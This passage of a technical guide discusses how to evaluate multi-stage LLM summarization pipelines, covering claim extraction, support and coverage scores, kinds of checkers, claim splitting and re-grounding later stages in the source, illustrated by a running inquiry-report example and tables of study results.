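| Elements missing | 58% / 68% / 53% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Conflicting | 79% / 88% / 63% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

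A developer who monitored only the format would have concluded that the pipeline worked better with damaged evidence. The audit stage detected the damage in all 141 of its validly formatted outputs for the three damaged versions, although 6 of these also contained false assurance. But none of the 112 validly formatted escalation outputs for those versions recovered from the problem.

The zeros are hard to interpret, however, because the model judged validity itself. It approved every validly formatted output for clean evidence and none for damaged evidence. If it withheld approval because the evidence was inadequate, that was the right response, but the scoring counted it as a failure. The improvement in format is also weak evidence of a general pattern. About half of the clean outputs had invalid format, which left a lot of room for improvement, and the increase for the versions with missing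 elements was small enough to be chance. The experiment used one model and a single run.

The lack of recovery is less surprising, because a stage that detects a missing detail cannot restore it without another source. Rahman did not test whether further retrieval or a human reviewer would have helped. A specification should therefore name a source where a later stage can look up missing evidence or, if there is none, the person who decides what to do.

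### Where requirements come from and why they change

The inquiry specification was easy to write because its example errors were already known. In a real project, developers discover many requirements by reading outputs and noticing what is wrong with them.

Old prompt versions record some of these discoveries. In *SPADE*, Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024) noticed that developers often respond to a bad output by adding an instruction, and that each added instruction suggests a requirement. In their movie recommendation example, the developer asks for a concise note in version 3, limits it to 100 words in version 4, and in version 7 forbids any mention of the user's race or other sensitive attributes. Across 19 pipelines with 3 to 11 prompt versions each, about 65 percent of the categories of change they identified concerned content, and the rest concerned structure.

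Their system used GPT-4 to turn such changes into assertions, small tests that return true or false. An assertion can be ordinary code, such as a word count, or another model call. A few prompt changes could produce more than 50 assertions, many of them redundant, so the system used about 75 labeled examples per pipeline to choose a smaller set. It also kept assertions for errors that did not occur in the examples, unless another assertion already covered those errors. Across nine pipelines, the system used 14 percent fewer assertions than simpler methods and had a 21 percent lower rate of false failures, in which an assertion rejects a good output.

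This approach can miss errors in intermediate outputs, because a prompt's history reflects only the errors that someone noticed. If nobody has read the chunk summaries, the prompt that produces them probably contains no instruction about deferred decisions, and a system that analyzes that prompt's history will not suggest one.

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine experienced practitioners developed assertions for a pipeline that extracted well-known people and organizations from tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, and the participants could edit them and grade outputs as good or bad. The tool then selected the assertions that best matched their grades.

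As they graded, five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria for new kinds of errors, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. The researchers call this criteria drift. Two participants first rejected any output containing an item that was not a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most items were proper nouns. Participants could also agree on a written criterion but interpret it differently. They agreed that outputs should not contain hashtags, but one wanted "#Nike" left out entirely, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same test for the hashtag character, which matched only the second participant's grades.

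The study was small, and each session allowed at most 40 minutes with the tool, so it cannot show whether the criteria would settle. Shankar and colleagues doubt they would, because the changes depended on the model's outputs. They compare the process to how teachers revise a grading scheme after seeing common mistakes and then regrade earlier work.

The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns may reflect a better understanding of the task, or participants may have got used to the model's mistakes. In the inquiry pipeline, the needs of the next stage help distinguish these two explanations. A checker can safely start accepting "postponed" for "deferred" because a merging call can still describe the decision correctly, but accepting "rejected" because it appears often would let the original error through. Each verdict in the record should therefore include the version of the criteria used,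 and the checker should judge earlier outputs again when a criterion changes.

Having people choose the criteria also made a difference in a separate comparison of EvalGen and SPADE, in which the researchers chose EvalGen's criteria. On a pipeline for product descriptions, EvalGen's 4 assertions caught 73 percent of the bad outputs, and SPADE's 9 caught 49 percent. But both sets rejected 39 percent of the good outputs, which is too many for assertions that can stop a pipeline. On a medical pipeline, both caught only a third of the bad outputs.

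Later systems are designed to change their criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons (2025)* describes a method that adds grading criteria, such as a requirement to include only details backed by evidence, as new weaknesses appear during a model's training. *Feedback-to-Rubrics (2026)* starts from experts' margin comments on a text. A model uses the current criteria to predict those comments, and another model revises the criteria where the predictions fail.

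Automatic revision can also make criteria worse. *ResearchRubrics (2025)* tested grading criteria for research agents and reports that adding short, concrete examples improved agreement between human and model graders by 3 to 4 percent on yes-or-no verdicts. When a model expanded the criteria, agreement fell by 15 to 20 percent, possibly because the longer wording changed their meaning or emphasis. For the inquiry pipeline, "Keep the status of each decision, for example 'deferred' rather than 'rejected'" is probably better than a paragraph about accuracy.

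Even a well-written criterion may have little effect on a model acting as the checker. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge (2026)* describes a test on 1,000 health conversations that reversed the criteria but kept the answers the same. The verdicts should have reversed too, but they did for only 16.8 percent of the pairs with answers by Gemma and 32.2 percent of those with answers by LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been imperfect even though the researchers checked them by hand. A developer can run the same test on the inquiry pipeline by telling the checker to approve only summaries that leave out dissents. If it still approves a summary that mentions the three inspectors, it is not applying the criterion.

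## Checking one intermediate summary against its inputs

A checker given the summary of chunk 7, the chunk itself and the specification can measure support and coverage, but it needs a separate pass for each.

### Turning sentences into claims

The support pass begins by dividing the summary into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe a method called Claimify that does this in three steps, each with its own model prompt. The first removes anything nobody could verify, such as the opinion that a meeting was regrettable. The second looks for ambiguity and resolves it only if a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning from the surrounding text. The third splits the clarified sentence into claims and adds, in brackets, any context the sentence only implied, so that the checker can see which words the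 model inferred. For example, "It turned down the repair that month" might become "The board turned down the repair [in March]".

Claimify extracts no claims from a sentence if it cannot resolve an ambiguity in it. That is sensible when the aim is to avoid judging something the writer may not have meant. In an intermediate summary, however, the checker should report an ambiguous sentence as a defect, because the next call also has to choose a reading.

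Deciding how much context a claim needs is harder. People disagree about whether a claim makes sense on its own, so Metropolitansky and Larson propose testing whether the missing context changes the verdict. They write the fullest version of the claim, find evidence for the short and full versions separately, and compare the results. In their example, a sentence reports that John Smith supported government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles. The short claim "John Smith supports government regulations" seems clear, but a checker might find evidence that he opposes healthcare regulation and call the claim false. In chunk 7, "The board deferred the repair" is sufficient if the chunk discusses only one repair, but if it discusses two, the claim has to specify which one the board deferred.

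Mistakes in this step affect everything after it. On 396 Microsoft Copilot answers, 99 percent of the claims Claimify extracted followed from the text, compared with 89 percent for the weakest of the four methods tested. VeriScore also reached 99 percent, but its claims covered only 56 percent of the verifiable details, while Claimify's covered 88 percent. A checker using VeriScore would therefore not check almost half of these details, and the 99 percent score would not show that they were missing. All the methods ran on GPT-4o, and the results may differ for other models or kinds of text.

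*VetScore* (2026) reports a manual check of a similar step in a system for veterinary questions. Of 120 text segments, 11 had problems, most often a slight change of meaning. Correcting them changed the scores by an average of only 0.006 across the 120 segments. But the problem with the repair was also a slight change of meaning, so in the inquiry pipeline even a rare change of this kind could hide the error or create a false one.

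As a precaution, *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model that extracts claims only the text under review, not the source. A model that could also read chunk 7 might write "deferred" where the summary has "rejected", and the check would then miss the error. The instructions also require the model to keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may".

### Finding evidence and giving a verdict

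The checker next looks for the sentences in the chunk that bear on each claim. A model can overlook a contradiction when it reads a long text all at once, but it can miss evidence spread across several passages when it reads them separately, so Yu and colleagues do both. Their program splits the source into overlapping groups of sentences and has a model judge each claim against each group. A contradiction in any group outranks support in another, and support outranks a lack of evidence. The model then judges the claim again against the whole source, using the earlier result only as a hint about where to look and selecting the evidence sentences again.

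One example is a set of rules for a free trial. A claim about these rules is that verified new users can extend the trial once by seven days. Three sentences together support this claim, but no group of sentences contains all three, so the claim seems unsupported until the model reads the whole text.

Each claim receives one of three verdicts. It is entailed if the source supports it, contradicted if the source conflicts with it, and baseless if the source contains nothing to settle it. Entailed and contradicted claims must come with evidence sentences, and baseless claims must have none. For example, "The board rejected the repair" is contradicted, and the evidence is the sentence in chunk 7 that records the deferral. A contradiction usually means the model misread something in its input, while a baseless claim suggests that it added something. A fourth verdict, inconclusive, is still needed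 where chunk 7 itself is unclear.

### Reversing the check for coverage

For coverage, the checker lists the important facts in chunk 7 and looks for each one in the summary. It is best to write the list before reading the summary, because afterwards it is easier to dismiss an omitted fact as unimportant.

*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) calls these items key facts and defines each as a short sentence with one piece of information and at most two or three entities. A model receives the list and the summary. For each key fact, it judges whether a reader could infer the fact from the summary and, if so, from which lines. Song and colleagues think the list is best written by people, who know what matters in their field, but their system can also use a model to write it.

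The two scores are simple fractions:

support = supported claims in the output ÷ all claims in the output

coverage = important input facts found in the output ÷ all important input facts

Suppose the summary of chunk 7 contains 10 claims, 9 of them supported by the chunk, and keeps 8 of the 12 important facts the checker listed. (A real summary of 1,600 tokens would contain many more claims.) Support is 9/10, or 90 percent, and coverage is 8/12, or about 67 percent. One mistake lowers both scores because "The board rejected the repair" is the unsupported claim and "The board deferred the repair" is one of the four missing facts.

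The score depends on whether claims, sentences or whole answers are counted. Song and colleagues calculate their equivalent of support from whole sentences, so one wrong detail makes the entire sentence count as wrong. If the 10 claims came from 4 sentences, the same summary would score 3/4, or 75 percent. Yu and colleagues flag a whole answer if any claim in it fails. A reported score therefore means little unless its unit is stated. The score also includes the checker's mistakes, which need a separate correction.

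### Which text to use as the reference

A chunk summary's immediate input is the original source text, unless the call also received earlier summaries as context. A merge's immediate input differs from its source. For example, the immediate input of M2, the second-level summary for chunks 6 to 10, is the five summaries S6 to S10, while its source is the five chunks. Checking a claim in M2 against both the summaries and the chunks gives four possible results.

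| Do summaries S6 to S10 support it? | Do chunks 6 to 10 support it? | Meaning | Example of a claim in M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Sound | Engineers reported corrosion in June |
| Yes | No | Inherited error | The board rejected the repair |
| No | Yes | Outside knowledge or luck | The board deferred the repair |
| No | No | New error | The board approved the repair |

The claim about the rejected repair is an inherited error, because the merging call accurately repeated it from S7. If M2 has 20 claims and the rest are sound, the summaries support 100 percent of them and the chunks support 95 percent. Rewriting the merging prompt would not help, because the merging call followed its prompt.

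The claim in the third row is true, but S7 has "rejected", so the merging call did not get "deferred" from its input. The model may have drawn on news coverage of the inquiry in its training data, or it may have paraphrased "rejected" carelessly and produced the right word by accident. Neither would work reliably on the next document. The record may also be incomplete, and the claim may have come from a text that the merging call received but the record does not list.

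Checking every text only against its immediate input requires less reading, because M2's five summaries contain about 8,000 tokens and its five chunks about 40,000, but it can miss small changes that add up over several steps. For example, if a chunk says "The board deferred the repair", the first summary might say that the board "did not approve" it, which the chunk implies. A second summary might change this to "turned down", which a checker could reasonably accept, and the final text would then be wrong although every step had passed. Comparing at least some merged claims with the chunks guards against this. Following one claim through several levels is a separate task.

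Some evaluations use outside knowledge as the reference. Liu and colleagues argue that checking only against the source penalizes human writers, who often add correct background. When they allowed evidence from outside the source, the human summaries scored higher than the models' on all four automatic measures. When they checked only against the source, the human summaries fell below the models' average on one of five datasets, a collection of science news written for general readers. The instructions for that dataset invited explanations of technical terms.

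Explanations that the model adds may be welcome in a pipeline's final text. In an intermediate output they are a problem because the next call cannot distinguish them from the inquiry's findings. Yu and colleagues apply the same standard to systems that answer from a company's documents. A statement about a subscription plan can be true in general and still count as unfaithful if the documents do not support it.

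### Four kinds of checker

The checker that takes the least compute is ordinary code that looks up strings and numbers. It needs only the two texts and a list of what to compare. It can confirm that every date, amount and name in the summary also appears in the chunk. Unless a programmer allows for these cases, it will wrongly reject a correct total that the model calculated, or "twelve" where the chunk has "12". It will also wrongly accept "The board rejected the repair in March", because the board, the repair and March all appear in chunk 7.

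Measures of word overlap extend string matching to whole texts, but they are poor guides to quality. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 automatic measures with human ratings of more than 1,500 summaries and found that word overlap had a weak or even negative correlation with the ratings. This result concerns a summary's general quality, so it is not a reason to stop checking the summary's dates against its inputs.

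Entailment models are trained to judge whether one text implies another. They are usually small, and they are fast and can run on an organization's own hardware. They need a claim and a passage short enough to compare, and they have difficulty when the evidence is scattered or requires reasoning. Their quality also depends on their configuration. Metropolitansky and Larson judged 80 claims themselves and compared their verdicts with those of models. An entailment model's verdicts differed from theirs on 32 claims in one configuration and 12 in another, while a prompted GPT-4o's differed on 5.

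Question-based checkers write questions about the summary, answer them from both the summary and the source, and compare the answers. They need one model to write the questions and another to answer them. Whether they catch an error depends on the questions. "What did the board decide about the repair?" exposes the error in the summary of chunk 7, but "Did the board approve the repair?" does not, because the answer is no in both texts. To check coverage, the checker writes questions about the chunk and answers them from the summary.

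The fourth kind is a language model judge, a general model with a prompt that explains the task. It needs no training and can give reasons and cite sentences, but it costs more per claim. A judge may also favor text similar to its own, so Liu and colleagues left out each model's ratings of its own summaries. The remaining ratings agreed with those of the human raters, who preferred human summaries on informativeness and faithfulness.

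Two studies compared the accuracy of checkers. Song and colleagues used FRANK, a set of 2,246 news summaries by older systems, and measured the correlation between each checker's scores and human judgments of faithfulness, where 1 is a perfect correlation. *HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) used five sets of claims and summaries and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported texts a checker accepts and the share of unsupported texts it rejects. Guessing scores 50 percent. Two of the checkers *HalluTree* compared come from *MiniCheck* (2024).

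| Checker | Kind | Correlation on FRANK | Balanced accuracy, average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Word overlap | 0.32 | not tested |
| SummaC-Conv | Entailment | 0.83 | not tested |
| AlignScore | Entailment | not tested | 71.8% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | Entailment | not tested | 73.5% |
| QAFactEval | Question-based | 0.84 | not tested |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | Language model judge | 0.84 | not tested |
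| GPT-4o | Language model judge | not tested | 72.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | Language model trained for checking | not tested | 76.1% |

On these tests, the choice between entailment, questions and a judge made little difference to the scores, and the kind of text made more. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scored 83.0 percent on claims from Wikipedia and 65.5 percent on one set of news summaries, so a developer has to test a checker on the pipeline's own documents. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, and a current judge may do considerably better.

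Oomen and colleagues built a system that sends claims the source states directly to entailment models, and has a language model write out the reasoning for claims that combine several facts. The system averaged 74.6 percent, which fell to 67.2 percent when they treated every claim as directly stated. This matters for merges because a chunk summary consists largely of statements taken from one passage, but a merged summary may conclude that the board repeatedly delayed safety work, which no single sentence in the chunks will confirm.

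On 408 answers, the newer method of Yu and colleagues found 71.8 percent of those with unsupported content, and 84.5 percent of the answers it flagged did contain some. It did much better than the other detectors in the comparison. Checkers are hard to rank partly because the test labels are incomplete. When the researchers relabeled a larger set of 2,675 answers, they found 1.68 times as many cases of unsupported content as the original labels recorded. With the old labels, correct detections of the additional cases would have counted as false alarms.

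### How finely to split claims

Many checking systems split sentences into the smallest possible facts, but evidence is mixed on whether this makes verification easier. *MiniCheck* reports that splitting claims into two to four facts made almost no difference to GPT-4 and had inconsistent effects on specialized checkers, while multiplying the cost by two to four. It recommends not splitting claims until doing so clearly improves accuracy.

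In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tried to explain why earlier studies disagreed. They tested several splitting methods with weaker and stronger checkers, on single claims from Wikipedia and on longer ChatGPT answers. The table shows balanced accuracy for two of the methods, VeriScore and FactScore. VeriScore keeps only verifiable claims, and FactScore splits as finely as it can.

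| Text and checker | No splitting | VeriScore | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

Fine splitting helped the weak checker slightly on short claims and hurt the strong one badly. On the longer answers, moderate splitting helped both checkers, and the finest splitting hurt both. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off:

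accuracy without splitting = A(original) × (1 − e)

accuracy with splitting = A(parts) × (1 − D) × (1 − R)

A is the checker's accuracy on texts of a given complexity, e is the chance that a single search for evidence goes wrong, D is the error from splitting, and R is the accumulated error from searching separately for every part. With invented values of 0.05 for both e and D and 0.15 for R, a weak checker whose accuracy rises from 0.60 on whole claims to 0.80 on the parts improves from 0.57 to about 0.65 overall. A strong checker whose accuracy rises only from 0.85 to 0.90 drops from about 0.81 to 0.73 overall, because its smaller gain on simpler claims doesn't offset the added errors from splitting and searching.

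The researchers also read cases where splitting had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Some splits left out context or the relation between two facts. Others produced vague claims such as "the event was a success", broke simple facts into redundant pieces, or changed the meaning. Having a model review and correct the splits raised GPT-4o-mini's score with FactScore on the ChatGPT answers from 57.9 to 67.0 percent, so poor splits caused much of the damage.

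In another experiment, a model had to split texts made of one to nine joined sentences into a fixed number of claims. For single sentences, the F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses, was 0.94 without splitting and 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. The best number of claims was never higher than the number of sentences.

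Most of these experiments searched Google or Wikipedia for evidence. A checker of chunk 7 already has the right text, so the search error should be smaller and splitting less risky. Some search error remains because the checker still has to find the right sentences within 8,000 tokens. *MiniCheck* also supplied the documents directly and found no consistent benefit from splitting.

In a later study, *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to how systems match evidence to claims. They split 399 complex rumors from Twitter and had annotators mark the evidence and the correct verdict for each part. When a model received each part with its own evidence and verdict, its F1 score on the whole rumors rose from 0.564 to 0.627. When the researchers instead repeated all the evidence after every part, the score was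 0.587, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Without the correct verdicts for the parts, the score fell to 0.549 even with matched evidence, lower than with no splitting.

Claims can also be too large to check reliably. According to *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a checker that treats a compound statement as one unit tends to accept it when the evidence supports only part of it. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that splitting methods often produce claims larger or smaller than the size at which a particular checker works best.

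Splitting the summary of chunk 7 into clauses is a reasonable starting point. "The board rejected the repair in March because of its cost" contains a decision, a date and a reason. Checking these as three separate claims shows the developer which one is wrong, which is useful even if splitting doesn't improve accuracy. Splitting further has little benefit. Metropolitansky and Larson observe that splitting has no natural end, since a claim that California banned plastic bags also contains the claim that California exists.

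The splitting method also changes the score. If a finer method split the 9 supported claims in the example into 18 and left the unsupported one whole, support would rise from 90 to about 95 percent without any change to the summary. Two pipelines' support scores are therefore comparable only if the same method extracted the claims.

### Errors near the end of a summary

A checker who reads only the beginning of each summary will probably overestimate how well the source supports it. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) divided summaries into five equal parts and used an entailment model to score how well the source supported each part. For three of the four models tested, the last part usually had the lowest score, and the drop was larger in long summaries. Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of 7,000-token articles scored between 0.73 and 0.75 in the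 first four parts and 0.64 in the last. The fourth model, Mistral 7B, often scored lowest at the beginning.

Closing sentences often combine points from across a text, so an entailment model that compares each fact with one source sentence at a time may score them too low. This could explain some of the drop, but when human summaries of news articles were scored in the same way, their scores dipped in the middle and recovered at the end. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model attends more to its own earlier text as it writes. Llama gave its own text nearly four times as much attention during the final sentence as during the first or middle one, while Mistral's attention to its own text stayed about the same. This is a correlation in two models, and all four models were small, so larger ones may behave differently.

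The inquiry pipeline's chunk summaries are a fifth as long as their chunks, which is within the range Yang and colleagues call long. In their test, summarizing in chunks and merging the results reduced the problem. The gap between the last part and the average of the others fell from 10.3 points to 2.0, and the average score rose slightly, from about 0.72 to 0.77. But they measured only the merged summary. Each chunk summary may still be weakest at its end, and merging five of them would spread those weak passages through the result, making them impossible to identify by position. Recording the sentence number with every verdict on a chunk summary would therefore help show whether failures collect in the last few sentences. If they do, a shorter length limit or smaller chunks may help.

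### Telling compression from harmful omission

Whether coverage of 67 percent is a fault depends on which facts are missing. A summary a fifth as long as its chunk has to leave out most of the details, and good summaries leave out a lot. In Liu and colleagues' study, the better-rated human summaries were shorter relative to their sources than the models' summaries.

Suppose the four facts missing from the summary of chunk 7 are these:

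- The board deferred the repair.
- The deferral was to last only until the next budget.
- One board member voted against it.
- The last inspection had taken place two years earlier.

The specification requires every chunk summary to include decisions and dissents, so the first three omissions break it. But leaving the inspection date out of S7 saves space without losing the date if chunk 6 also gives it and S6 includes it, because the merging call still receives it. A developer can do more with a report of "8 of 12 facts kept, 3 required facts missing" than with the percentage.

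The specification will not settle every case. A checker can adapt Metropolitansky and Larson's test for missing context to missing facts by restoring the fact and checking whether a later text or a reader's conclusion would change. Restoring the time limit on the deferral changes the conclusion, because without it a reader may think the board put off the repair indefinitely. Such omissions deserve particular attention because every remaining claim can be true. Conditions, exceptions and reasons are easy to drop because the sentence still reads well without them.

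It also helps to look at what the summary included instead. Song and colleagues measure conciseness as the share of summary sentences that contain at least one key fact. If nearly every sentence in S7 contains a key fact and the summary is at its length limit, the limit is probably too tight for this chunk, and the developer should raise it or use smaller chunks. If a third of the sentences contain no key fact, there was room for the board member's vote, and the model included less important material instead.

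## Measuring what is lost when a stage cannot see the source

The check on the summary of chunk 7 showed that three required facts were missing. It does not measure how much worse this makes the final summary, or whether the merging calls would do better if they could read the chunks. To find out, a developer can run the same pipeline twice, changing only whether the later stages see the source, and compare the final outputs. Re-grounding means giving a later stage the source again, either in full or in selected passages.

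### Two runs that differ in one respect

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, ran this test on pipelines that solve mathematics problems. In the strict version, the first stage reads the problem and every later stage reads only the output of the stage before it. In the full version, each later stage also receives the original problem above its usual input, and its instruction stays the same. The decomposition tax is the difference in accuracy:

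TAX = acc(full) − acc(strict)

To measure one stage's share, they re-ground that stage alone. If g_i is the version in which only stage i gets the problem back, then:

STAGE_TAX(i) = acc(g_i) − acc(strict)

The shares need not add up to the total, because re-grounding either of two stages may rescue the same answers.

The study covered 21 open models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. Each version of each pipeline answered 200 problems per model from GSM-Hard, a harder rewrite of a set of school word problems, and 200 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On the main four-stage pipeline, the loss was clearly above zero for 16 of 20 models on GSM-Hard and 17 of 20 on MATH-500. The table shows the MATH-500 results for gemma-3-12B, the worst case, and for the three newest models.

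| Model | Only the first stage sees the problem | Every stage sees it | Loss in points | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 40.5 | 79.5% |
| gemma-4-12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 37.0 | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 22.5 | 81.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 10.0 | 71.0% |

For gemma-3-12B, re-grounding recovered 63 percent of the gap between the strict pipeline and a single call. This was also the median across all comparisons in which the single call led by more than 5 points. But the re-grounded pipelines still scored 7 points below a single call on average, so it is usually better not to split a problem that fits in one call.

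The full version also reads more text, and the extra length might help by itself. To test this, Bu and colleagues gave three models a placebo on GSM-Hard, a copy of the problem with all but at most one word blanked out. The placebo added at least 60 percent as many tokens as the real problem, and accuracy fell by 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0 points. Giving the models half of the problem's words also recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, and giving them three quarters recovered only 15 to 40 percent. Nobody has tested how well the strict pipeline could do if it spent the same extra tokens on longer reasoning or a second attempt.

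### What the sending stage keeps

The instruction given to a single stage strongly affects how much information a pipeline loses. Suppose a problem says that Ann has 12 more books than Ben and that they have 40 together, then asks how many Ann has. A stage told to list only the quantities and the question passes on "12 books, 40 books, find Ann's books". The next stage cannot tell from this that 12 is a difference and 40 is a total.

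Bu and colleagues varied two things about such a stage in a three-stage pipeline: whether its instruction also asked for "every relationship stated between them", and whether it wrote a list or prose. These are gemma-3-12B's losses on MATH-500, in points:

| What the stage passes on | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

In the list format, the clause about relationships cut the loss from 36.5 to 7.0 points. It reduced the loss for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. Averaged over the nine models, leaving out the relationships added 6.3 points to the loss, and writing a list added 5.2. On GSM-Hard, the format made little difference for most models.

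These numbers partly reflect an unusually narrow instruction, which asked for the "numerical quantities". When the researchers removed mathematical vocabulary from the three-stage prompts, the loss with the condensed list shrank by 11.5 to 35.0 points on each of the seven models that had shown a loss. In a four-stage pipeline, however, the loss remained on four of five models after the same rewording. A prompt that asks for a summary is rarely so narrow, but it can cause the same kind of loss. For example, the summary may omit the order of the deferral and the corrosion report.

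### Where to show the source again

If only one stage can see the source again, a later stage can be a better choice than an earlier one, even though it depends on the earlier stage's output. Bu and colleagues tested this on a pipeline in which one stage restates the problem faithfully, the next condenses the restatement into a list, and another works from the list. Showing the source to the stage that received the list worked better than showing it to the stage that wrote the list, on all seven models and both benchmarks.

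For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, re-grounding the receiving stage raised accuracy by 23.5 points, almost as much as the 25.0 from re-grounding every stage. Re-grounding the writing stage lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, and it lowered accuracy to some degree for all seven models on this benchmark, probably because the writing stage already had a good restatement and was still instructed to condense.

The same reasoning applies to the inquiry report. The call that summarized chunk 7 received the whole chunk and still changed "deferred" to "rejected". Giving it the chunk again changes nothing, but the chunk would give new information to the merging call that writes M2, which never received the word "deferred".

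Bu and colleagues had also proposed a more ambitious rule, which failed when they tested it. Under this rule, a condensed input hurts a stage only if the stage must answer without reasoning first. They fixed seven predictions before running two new pipelines, and four of these could distinguish the rule from a simpler one based only on what the sending stage keeps. The rule failed three of these four tests, and the fourth turned out to be unusable. In one of the new pipelines, the stage that could reason first gained more from seeing the problem than the stage that had to answer at once, on all four models (46.0 points against 9.0 for gemma-3-12B). Nobody can yet predict from a pipeline's prompts which stage will lose the most, so a developer has to re-ground the stages one at a time and measure how much each improves.

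### Evidence from other tasks

Both benchmarks are mathematical, and omissions do more damage in a mathematics problem than in a summary, because one missing relationship can make the answer impossible to find. On LastLetter, a simple task without mathematics, the loss was smaller in all four comparisons, though these covered only two models. The study included no frontier model, and it is a preprint whose code and data are available only on request. Bu and colleagues published their failed predictions, which is reassuring, but they had registered the study for a different main claim that they later withdrew, and they first wrote down the full grouping of their statistical tests after the experiments had ended.

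In a 2023 experiment by Radhakrishnan and others, a Claude model answered questions on four tasks. Its accuracy was 85.6 percent when it worked through subquestions in one shared context and 81.8 percent when it answered each subquestion in a separate context. The number of calls also changed, so the 3.8-point drop does not measure the effect of lost visibility alone.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) reports a test closer to summarization, in which six models, including gpt-6.1-sol, had to learn the hidden rules of 56 small text games. In one version, eight agents played one life each, one after another. Each left the next a note of at most 300 characters, based on its own life and the previous note. After eight lives, these chains had learned about as much as a single agent that kept its whole history did after four.

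In another version, the writer of each note could also read the full record of all earlier lives, while the length limit and the next player's input stayed the same. Access to the record recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss in the games where the loss was largest, although among three models examined separately, it recovered most of the loss for the two stronger ones. Notes by gpt-6.1-sol contained 47 percent of a game's rules with this access, compared with 24 percent without it. Telling the writers to record evidence, revise the inherited note or keep a structured ledger changed little.

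Liu attributes most of the loss to writing summaries from summaries, which is also how incremental updating and compaction work. The length limit cannot explain the loss, because the designers had stated the rules of every game in 300 characters. Players had to infer those rules from several lives, whereas the inquiry report states its findings outright, so a pipeline that summarizes stated facts may lose less.

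### Merging summaries with source passages

The most direct evidence on summaries comes from Ou and Lapata, who gave the merging calls passages from the source. They compared three ways of choosing the passages:

- **Extract:** a separate model, trained to pick out important sentences, selects up to 20 from each chunk.
- **Retrieve:** the program cuts the chunk into passages of about 100 tokens and uses the chunk's summary as a search query to find the closest ones.
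- **Cite:** the model cites numbered passages as it writes the summary, and the program keeps the passages with the most citations.

The passages, together about as long as the summaries, then either replaced the summaries in the next merge or accompanied them as support. At higher levels, each method chose from the passages that the level below had passed on. The passages kept their original wording, but any left out at the first level could not return later.

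The test set had 151 legal texts and 194 narrative ones. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B on two measures. PRISMA compares the facts in a summary with those in an expert's summary, and AlignScore is an entailment model that compares the summary with the source.

| Input to the merging calls | Legal, PRISMA | Legal, AlignScore | Narrative, PRISMA | Narrative, AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
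| Summaries only | 48.2 | 76.3 | 42.2 | 57.8 |
| Summaries and extracted sentences | 49.7 | 79.0 | 45.6 | 58.5 |
| Summaries and retrieved passages | 49.8 | 78.8 | 44.3 | 59.3 |
| Summaries and cited passages | 46.8 | 83.9 | 40.8 | 57.0 |
| Extracted sentences only | 42.7 | 79.9 | 23.5 | 59.7 |
| Retrieved passages only | 43.8 | 80.3 | 25.4 | 66.7 |
| Cited passages only | 40.6 | 85.8 | 21.8 | 78.4 |

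Adding extracted sentences to the intermediate summaries improved the final result, judged against the experts' summaries, by 1.5 points on legal texts and 3.4 on narrative ones. Adding cited passages made it slightly worse. Replacing the intermediate summaries with source text lowered the score with every method, by 17 to 20 points on the narrative texts. Ou and Lapata found that summaries written from passages alone focused on casual dialogue and scene descriptions. A summary can mention several events in the space a passage uses for one. Raising the merging limit from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens helped the smaller 8B model only a little. With retrieved passages alone, its narrative score rose from 23.3 to 27.9, well below the 38.4 it had reached at 8,000 tokens with both summaries and passages.

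The inquiry report suggests why extraction may work better than the other two methods. The summary of chunk 3 omits the inspectors' dissent, so a search based on that summary is unlikely to return the passage about it, and the summary has no sentence that could cite it. A model that picks sentences from chunk 3 itself might select the dissent. Retrieval is better suited to checking the claim about the repair, because a search for "the board rejected the repair" would probably find the passage that records the deferral.

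These gains are much smaller than those in mathematics, and the comparison is less strict because Ou and Lapata had no placebo and gave the merging calls inputs that were longer as well as better. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which are now old.

### Scores that reward copying

The two measures in the table rank the methods in nearly opposite order. On the narrative texts, merging from cited passages alone has the best AlignScore (78.4) and the worst PRISMA score (21.8). A developer who used only AlignScore would therefore choose the method that produced the least useful summaries.

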